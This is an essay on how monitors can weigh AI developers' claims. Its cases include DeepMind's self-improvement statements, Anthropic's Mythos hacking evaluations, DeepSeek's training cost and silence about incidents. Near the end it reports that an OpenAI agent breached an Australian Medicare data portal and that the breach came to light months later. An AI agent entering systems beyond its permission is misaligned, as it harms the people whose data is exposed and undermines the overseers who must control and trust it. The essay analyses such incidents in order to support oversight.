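Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the main evidence was a steady rise in Google's internal index of AI capability, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. On 29 November, the laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

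Both statements could be true. Suppose research is getting harder, so that without AI tools the same staff would make 20% less progress this year than last, and the tools make the staff 25% more productive. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, progress continues at last year's pace. AI is then a major factor in the progress, even though progress has not accelerated.

The safety report's other figures fit this explanation. The News International reports that the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. Kavukcuoglu also qualified the claim in the same interview, saying that nothing had changed overnight and that investments chosen six or seven months earlier had gradually produced results (Al Bayan, 2026, in Arabic, from the Financial Times). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys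 to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) describes a podcast from the same week in which he said that AI agents now control part of the laboratory's computing budget and run experiments for the next model, but that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

Each statement also suited its audience. Google's safety framework calls for stronger precautions once AI greatly accelerates AI research, so the safety report was an awkward place to announce an acceleration. The interview came a month after Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day because investors doubted its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. Both statements could still be true, but these incentives make them less informative. Kavukcuoglu might, for example, have had a 90% chance of calling self-improvement a major factor if it had greatly sped up research, and a 60% chance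 if it had not. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5, so a monitor who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability of a great speedup from 50% to 60%.

The capability index would be much better evidence if outsiders could recalculate it. Google chose what goes into it, and if it has few data points, the line could look steady despite a recent change.

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos

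In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, saying it was too good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some "in every major operating system and every major web browser." More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details.

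Anthropic's silence about the details of the flaws looked suspicious to some readers. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a critic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" because outsiders could not test the model. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance of exaggeration at 50%. But Anthropic had a good reason for its silence, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The silence was also temporary, because software makers normally publish a record when they fix a serious flaw. An invented claim of thousands of flaws would therefore have become harder to sustain every month.

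By June there was enough public evidence for an outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed Mythos seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some skeptics had seen no difference between the two models, but they had made an honest error. They had been looking at results from an early internal version of Mythos that shared its name with the later one.

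The review was not fully independent of Anthropic, which had designed one of the benchmarks behind the jump. But the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

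The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much funded searching. Mythos gave the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked, one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools.

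The curl result is weak evidence against Mythos. Other AI tools had already searched the code, so even a much better one would have found little if few flaws were left. A fairer test would give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same unsearched code. Epoch AI confirmed part of Anthropic's announcement. It concluded that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real, but that the gain in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain.

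### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote next to the figure that it excluded the cost of earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excluded salaries.

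Few people at first noticed DeepSeek's figure of $6 million for training V3. In January 2025 the company released a second model built on V3, and many journalists and investors began comparing the $6 million with the whole budgets of American developers. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, then estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and some readers took this as proof that DeepSeek had lied. The two figures don't conflict, because the $6 million was for a single training run and SemiAnalysis's estimate was for all the company's equipment.

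Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a closer comparison that month when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. By that measure, DeepSeek's run was perhaps five or ten times cheaper than an American one from some months earlier, rather than hundreds of times cheaper. But Amodei was arguing for restrictions on chip sales to China, and outsiders could not check the Sonnet figure either.

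They could partly check DeepSeek's, because anyone can download V3. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations*

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this main stage of training, which implies about 340 trillion calculations per second on each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for standard 16-bit arithmetic, a normal rate for a large training run. The claimed hours are plausible, although this calculation relies on DeepSeek's own token count. Readers were mainly responsible for the misreading, though DeepSeek may have welcomed it.

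### Which claims are expensive to fake

Khrushchev's boasts about missiles cost him nothing to make, and the same test of cost applies to AI developers.

| Evidence | How hard it is to fake | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Very hard: anyone can rerun the checker | How much people helped, and how many attempts failed |
| Test by an outside body | Hard if the tester chooses the tasks | Whether customers get the same version |
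| Capital spending | Hard: auditors, suppliers and satellites can confirm it | Whether the company is right to expect a return |
| Product in wide use | Hard: customers test it every day | What unreleased models can do |
| Benchmarks the developer chose | Easy | How the model did on the others |
| Forecasts and hints | Free | Nearly everything |

A developer can make its model look good by choosing which benchmark results to publish, even if every published score is correct. If two models are equally capable, each has an even chance of winning on any benchmark. If an outsider picks three benchmarks in advance, the chance that the developer's model wins all three is 12.5%. If the developer runs ten and publishes only three wins, the chance that it has at least three to publish is about 95%. If a better model would win 80% of the time, three wins on the outsider's benchmarks have a likelihood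 ratio of about 4 in favor of the developer's model being better, while three wins that the developer selected have a ratio of about 1.06.

A developer's choice of which test results to announce can matter a great deal. In an example from October 2026, *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) reports Argon's strong score on a single test of autonomous coding. On a composite of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Argon was several points behind two of Anthropic's models. Both results can be correct, but the composite is the better guide to general ability because Google did not choose the tests in it.

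Evidence that is hard to fake can also be misread. Alphabet's $205 billion is convincing evidence that its managers expect a great deal from AI or fear being left behind, but it does not show that their models are good. A machine-checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from the definitions given to the computer, so a reader still has to check that the theorem is the one announced.

Kavukcuoglu's interview contained both kinds of evidence. He was "100 percent" certain that Google would set the standard for the field, a forecast that requires no evidence. He also said that early signs for the newest model were very strong but, according to Al Bayan, declined to give the number of users or the market share, which would have been harder to fake. Companies often keep such numbers private, so his refusal is weak evidence, though the forecast is even weaker.

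### When silence is informative

Economists have an argument for treating silence as bad news. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove the quality of a product will usually do so, because buyers will otherwise assume the worst. Suppose five developers have safety results worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and the public assumes that a silent developer is average, at 3. The developers with 4 and 5 publish. The silent ones now average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes too, and then the one with 2, which leaves only the worst developer silent.

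This no longer holds if publishing also hurts the developer. If it gives away trade secrets worth 1 point, for example, the developers with 5 and 4 still publish, but the one with 3 gains nothing by publishing and stays silent, as do the two below it. Silence then shows only that a developer is not one of the top two.

AI developers are silent about a great deal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores them on 100 items of information that they could publish. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average had fallen to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models.

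The drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised the items and added secretive companies such as xAI. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points on average. Some scores changed much more, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and IBM gaining 31 points. A company could also score well with false disclosures, because the index measures how much companies disclose and not whether it is true.

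These scores help a monitor decide which silences to investigate. Most developers now keep their training computation secret, so another company's silence is almost no evidence of anything. When a company stops publishing the figure, a monitor has reason to ask why, although commercial rivalry is a likely answer. The missing fission papers gave similar reason to ask in 1942.

Silence about accidents is harder to interpret because news of them takes time to come out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI could have been slow to notice the breach, slow to investigate it or reluctant to report it, and the delay alone does not show which. To tell these apart,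 an investigator would need to know when OpenAI's staff first learned what the agent had done.

Whatever the cause, officials who heard nothing in July had little reason to feel reassured. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's agents caused a serious incident last month, and that victims hear of 10% of such incidents within a month and 80% within six. The probability falls only to 28% after one month of silence, and to 8% after six.

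A legal deadline for reporting incidents makes a developer's silence informative sooner. California's transparency law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it defines such incidents narrowly and does not require a report to a foreign government. Governments could also ask each developer the same question every month, such as whether any of its AI agents had entered an outside system without permission. A developer could still answer falsely, but an insider or a victim could expose such a specific lie.
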